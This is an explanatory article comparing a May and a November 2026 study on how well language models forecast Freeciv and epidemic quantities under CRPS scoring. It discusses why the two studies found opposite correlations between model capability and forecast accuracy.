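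Their explanation is that capable models recognise growth and project it further into the future, which raises their 90th percentile while their 10th stays about the same. When a war or a collapse ends the growth, the 90th percentile is far from the outcome, and the CRPS counts the full distance. A Brier score for a single threshold doesn't count that distance, and when they calculated one from the same forecasts, more capable models did better, with a correlation of 0.50.

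Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern outside the game. They showed models 60 days of unlabelled data from artificial epidemics that were growing quickly, and an intervention later cut transmission in each one. The correlation was −0.62. It was 0.61 when growth was steady and linear before a similar drop. For American measles seasons from 1928 to 1962, it was 0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead and −0.41 for forecasts 20 weeks ahead.

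In the November paper, the correlation for quantities in Freeciv was 0.59 and positive at every horizon. The paper doesn't cite the May study, and the two differ in many ways.

| | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | One continuation of each game | 1,000 copies of each game |
| Last turn forecast | 270 | 210 |
| Quantities | Treasury, territory, population, cities, technologies, score | No treasury; 240 of 300 questions on technologies or counts of events |
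| Models | 28, with capability from 114 to 155 | 24, with capability from 131 to 162 |
| Reasoning | Each provider's default | Lowest setting available |
| Percentiles | 10th to 90th | 5th to 95th |
| Score | CRPS | Excess CRPS on a common scale |

The longer horizon can't explain the reversal by itself, because in May the correlation was already −0.36 at turn 210, the last turn in the November test. Subtracting the floor can't explain it either, since that lowers every model's score on a question by the same amount.

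The choice of quantities is a more likely cause. At the longest horizon, Merrill and colleagues found negative correlations only for quantities that can fall. The strongest was for treasury, which lost more than 40 per cent from its peak in 91 per cent of cases. The correlation for the number of technologies, which can't fall, was 0.22. Four fifths of the November questions were about technologies or running totals of events, such as cities captured, which can't fall either. Except in questions about survival and civil war, the question generator also checked that the civilizations survived in every copy, so the most complete collapses were missing.

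Luck may also have contributed. The May study had 330 questions at each of seven horizons, or 2,310 in all, the same total as the June paper, which drew its questions from 11 games. If both used the same games, 11 continuations determined every answer at the longest horizon. A few more collapses than usual among them would have hurt all the models that expected growth. Merrill and colleagues give a 95 per cent interval of −0.72 to −0.02 for the correlation, but they calculated it by resampling the models and keeping the games fixed, so it doesn't account for this kind of luck.

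The lower reasoning setting in November could also matter. In May, the negative correlation was stronger (−0.56) among the 11 models that reasoned by default, though 11 models are too few to be sure. The November models were also generally newer.

Both studies found that the models' upper percentiles were usually too low. In May, among the quantities that can fall, only 61 per cent of outcomes at the longest horizon were below the forecast 90th percentile, when 90 per cent should have been. More capable models came closer to the right share because they set this percentile higher. According to Merrill and colleagues, this improved their scores on the rare questions where the outcome was very high, but the gain was smaller than the loss on the many questions where the outcome stayed near the median. The average score therefore depends on how often very high outcomes occur. A set of 11 continuations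 can include too many or too few of them by chance, but in 1,000 copies of each game they occur at close to the simulation's own rate.

The November result therefore doesn't show that the May finding came from noise, or that more capable models are now safe to rely on for long-range forecasts of things that can collapse. The two studies also can't show how much of the change came from using copies. A direct test would score the May forecasts against 1,000 copies of the games they were about, as Lee and colleagues did with their epidemic forecasts. If the correlation stayed negative, the choice of questions and models would be the main reason for the November result. If it became positive, the May finding in Freeciv would have depended on how a few games happened to end.
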